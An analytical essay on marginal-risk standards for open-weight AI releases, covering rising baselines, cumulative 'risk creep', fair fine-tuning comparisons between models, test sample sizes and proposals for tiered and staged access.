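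The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" in favour of judging openness against existing alternatives, such as closed models and other technologies. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them considered risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

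An absolute capability threshold can give a different answer from a comparison with models already released. Suppose the threshold is 60 points on some test. A model that scores 65 crosses it, but adds little risk if people can already download one that scores 64. If the best model available scores only 20, a new model that scores 50 adds a lot of risk without reaching the threshold.

Measured risk also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which one they meant. A pre-AI baseline is fixed, so it works much like an absolute threshold. OpenAI uses one when it compares a model's help to novices with the tools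 of 2021, and Anthropic used 2023 as its baseline for risk before safeguards, according to a June 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies. The release decisions for Inkling, Code World Model and Muse Glimmer used a post-AI baseline, which rises with every stronger release.

### Four small steps

A hypothetical example illustrates the possible effect of a rising baseline. Experts agree that an open-weight model scoring 60 or more on a test would be dangerous. The best open-weight model scores 40, and developers may publish any model that scores no more than 5 points above the current best.

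| Release | Score | Best model before it | Increase | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 40 | 5 | Yes |
| Second | 50 | 45 | 5 | Yes |
| Third | 55 | 50 | 5 | Yes |
| Fourth | 60 | 55 | 5 | Yes |

Every developer followed the rule, and people can now download a dangerous model. The rule would have prevented a single release that went from 40 to 60.

Lowering the limit wouldn't help much. With a limit of one point, developers would need 20 releases instead of four. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that the effect grows with the number of developers, since ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month together raise it by about 10%. In the example, a single developer that publishes every six months would take 18 months to get from the first release to the fourth, while four developers on the same schedule, with their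 releases evenly spaced, would take four and a half months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one, even when each release looks acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, made up of the companies whose frameworks allow this, calls it "risk creep".

Three other rules would have stopped the sequence at different points.

| Rule | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
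|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the current best model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Within 5 points of the best model on a fixed date (40) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| No more than 10 points added in total | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Must score below 60 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

The fixed-date rule is the strictest of these. It blocks two models that nobody considers dangerous, and it would become harder to defend each year. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others carry on, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

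The effect of the cumulative limit depends on whether it resets. If developers together may add 10 points each year, they reach 50 in the first year and 60 in the second, so the limit only slows the increase. The delay may still be useful if defenders use the time. The LessWrong post raises the idea of a permitted rate of increase, but its author had not seen anyone propose one.

An absolute cap matches the danger most closely, because it blocks only models that exceed a fixed threshold. But someone has to set that threshold, and developers rely on comparisons with released models partly because setting it is so hard. The cap also needs a safety margin to allow for fine-tuning.

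The rules also differ in what happens when one developer ignores them. Suppose a company publishes a model that scores 60 after the first release. Under the original rule, everyone else may now publish models that score up to 65. The other three rules still prohibit this.

Society adapts to new capabilities, and a defender of the rising baseline could cite this in its favour. Companies patch their software and laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA, so a score of 60 may be less alarming in two years than it is today. Tse and colleagues build this into their framework, where the same capability can be above or below the risk threshold depending on how resilient society is at the time. This is a good reason to review an absolute threshold from time to time, but it does little to justify a baseline that rises automatically after each stronger release, whether or not anyone's defences have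 improved.

### Does withholding a model change anything?

The hardest argument to answer is that withholding a model achieves little when attackers can use another one. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same:

- Attackers know that the other model can help them.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

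The first two conditions seem more plausible among open-weight models than elsewhere. Test scores for popular models are often public, and many of the models run in the same software. Williams and colleagues expect attackers to find it harder to switch from a closed model to an open one. They consider the third condition unlikely to hold, because two models may have different strengths. A new model with the same overall score as an old one could still be better at the one step where an attacker was stuck.

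Models with equal scores can also differ in who can use them. If a small model matches a very large one, many more people can run the small one at home. Thinking Machines called a finding of no new dangerous capability "important but not sufficient" and also considered how accessible Inkling was.

Accidents are different again, because the harm from a model that gives bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who use it, and the existence of an equally bad model doesn't excuse that harm.

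A commenter on the LessWrong post calculated how much risk an additional developer adds in a hypothetical case. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone, and each has a 10% chance of making it safe enough. The first to build such a system determines the outcome. With three developers, the chance of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89%. With two, it is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or about 86%, so the third developer adds less than three percentage points.

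The commenter was correcting the post, which had suggested that each developer's share of the risk would be much larger. But the result makes marginal risk look worse as a standard, because each of the three developers can truthfully say that stopping alone would hardly help, even though the danger would be removed if all three stopped. The example is about superintelligence rather than open weights, but the same arithmetic applies whenever several developers could each supply the same dangerous capability.

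Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure there. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

The original argument can still be right about a single decision. If a truly equivalent model is already public, a developer that withholds its own will probably prevent little misuse, and an absolute cap would block the release for a small gain in safety. The argument fails as a general policy because each company can use it to justify a release that the next company will cite. A comparison is much safer as a second test, for models that have already stayed below an absolute threshold.

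### When the baseline was never properly tested

The models in the baseline may themselves have had little testing. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss "a moving target". They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. The next developer could then use those models as its baseline.

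An estimate of marginal risk should include badly tested models, because attackers can use any public model regardless of how it was tested. Using those models to set the standard for new releases, however, would let the least careful developer decide what everyone else may publish. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

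Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This sounds like marginal risk, but it stops safety from getting worse, whereas a rule that allows each model to be 5 points more dangerous than the last lets safety decline with each release. The EU Code of Practice is closer to the transport principle, since its "similarly safe or safer" route generally requires the earlier model to pose an acceptable risk.

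An untested baseline also creates a practical problem, because nobody knows how capable the older model is. Williams and colleagues worry that a company will overestimate a competitor's model and so relax its own safeguards. If the competitor's model is open-weight, the company can at least run its own tests.

### What a fair comparison requires

A developer that compares two models for an open-weight release has to compare what attackers could make of them, so it has to fine-tune both with equal effort. In the next invented example, the new model scores 48 with its refusals removed and 64 after fine-tuning for skill. The older model scores 47 and 54. The limit is again 5 points.

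| New model | Older model | Measured difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed: 48 | Refusals removed: 47 | +1 | Release |
| Refusals removed: 48 | Fine-tuned: 54 | −6 | Release |
| Fine-tuned: 64 | Refusals removed: 47 | +17 | No release |
| Fine-tuned: 64 | Fine-tuned: 54 | +10 | No release |

Only the last row shows what the release would add for an attacker who can fine-tune. In the two middle rows, much of the difference comes from the testers having fine-tuned only one of the models. Fine-tuning only the new model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is the more cautious choice because it tends to overstate the added risk. A developer could make the opposite error by accident if it compared its own quick test with a competitor's published score from a thorough one, which would tend to understate the risk. Meta's comparison for Code World Model resembles the first row, because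 Meta fine-tuned none of the models.

Equal effort is hard to arrange because a developer knows how it trained its own model and may get more out of it with the same budget. It would help to use the same data and number of training configurations for both models, and to continue until neither is clearly improving. The developer should also look for versions of the older model that others have already fine-tuned. If one scores higher than the testers' own version, its score is the right baseline, because attackers can download it too.

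The result of the comparison also depends on the test. The fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on tacit knowledge but was clearly weaker at troubleshooting, so a developer that tested only tacit knowledge could have called the two models equivalent.

Short tests are a further problem, because chance affects both scores. If two models each get about half the answers right on separate sets of 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 770 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the margin, but a small test still can't reliably show whether a model is within a 5-point limit. Finding "no significant difference" on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the models perform alike.

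Even a perfect comparison of scores would leave a release's effect on real harm uncertain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

### Tiered and staged release

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would introduce levels of access between publishing a model and withholding it. In a tiered system, a model's risk determines who may use it and how. In a staged release, a developer widens access to one model over time.

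In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues proposed tiers of access under which most models could remain open. For models above defined safety thresholds, developers could limit downloads to credentialed researchers, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do, or let people work with a model in a sandbox that doesn't expose the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) assigns systems to tiers mainly by what they can do. A system with the capability of a higher tier goes into that tier even if its developer declares a harmless purpose, such as education. Within each tier, the conditions of access depend on how safe the system has proved to be.

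| Proposal | Levels of access | Tests attached |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Open weights, verified downloads, sandboxes | None fixed for each tier. AI safety institutes would develop thresholds and test methods. |
| Thinking Machines | Limited hosted access, monitored public access, open weights | Tests of harmful capability, including with guardrails removed. No pass marks yet. |
| *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* | Tiers based on capability | Dangerous-capability tests for the tier, and a check that safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning. |
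| Tse and colleagues | Full release, restricted or staged release, no release | Worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning before any open-weight release. |

Tse and colleagues also scale testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit. One that matches them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would need only simplified tests.

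This saves effort, but it reintroduces the problem of a moving baseline. If the best closed model scores 70, a planned open-weight model that scores 65 is close to the frontier and gets the standardised tests. If the best closed model scored 95, the same open model might get only a simplified check, although an attacker could do just as much with it. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with red lines that don't depend on other models, and they ask developers to periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release. They also call for new tests when a developer changes how it releases a model.

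Z.AI has already tried a staged release with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. Citing dual-use risks, it first gave the model to vetted security partners, who evaluated it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Tse and colleagues don't specify which tests the model had to pass or whether anyone fine-tuned it.

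Early access of this kind gives defenders time to fix weaknesses but doesn't replace a fine-tuning test. The MAIAM proposal includes such a test for safeguards, which current refusal training would fail.
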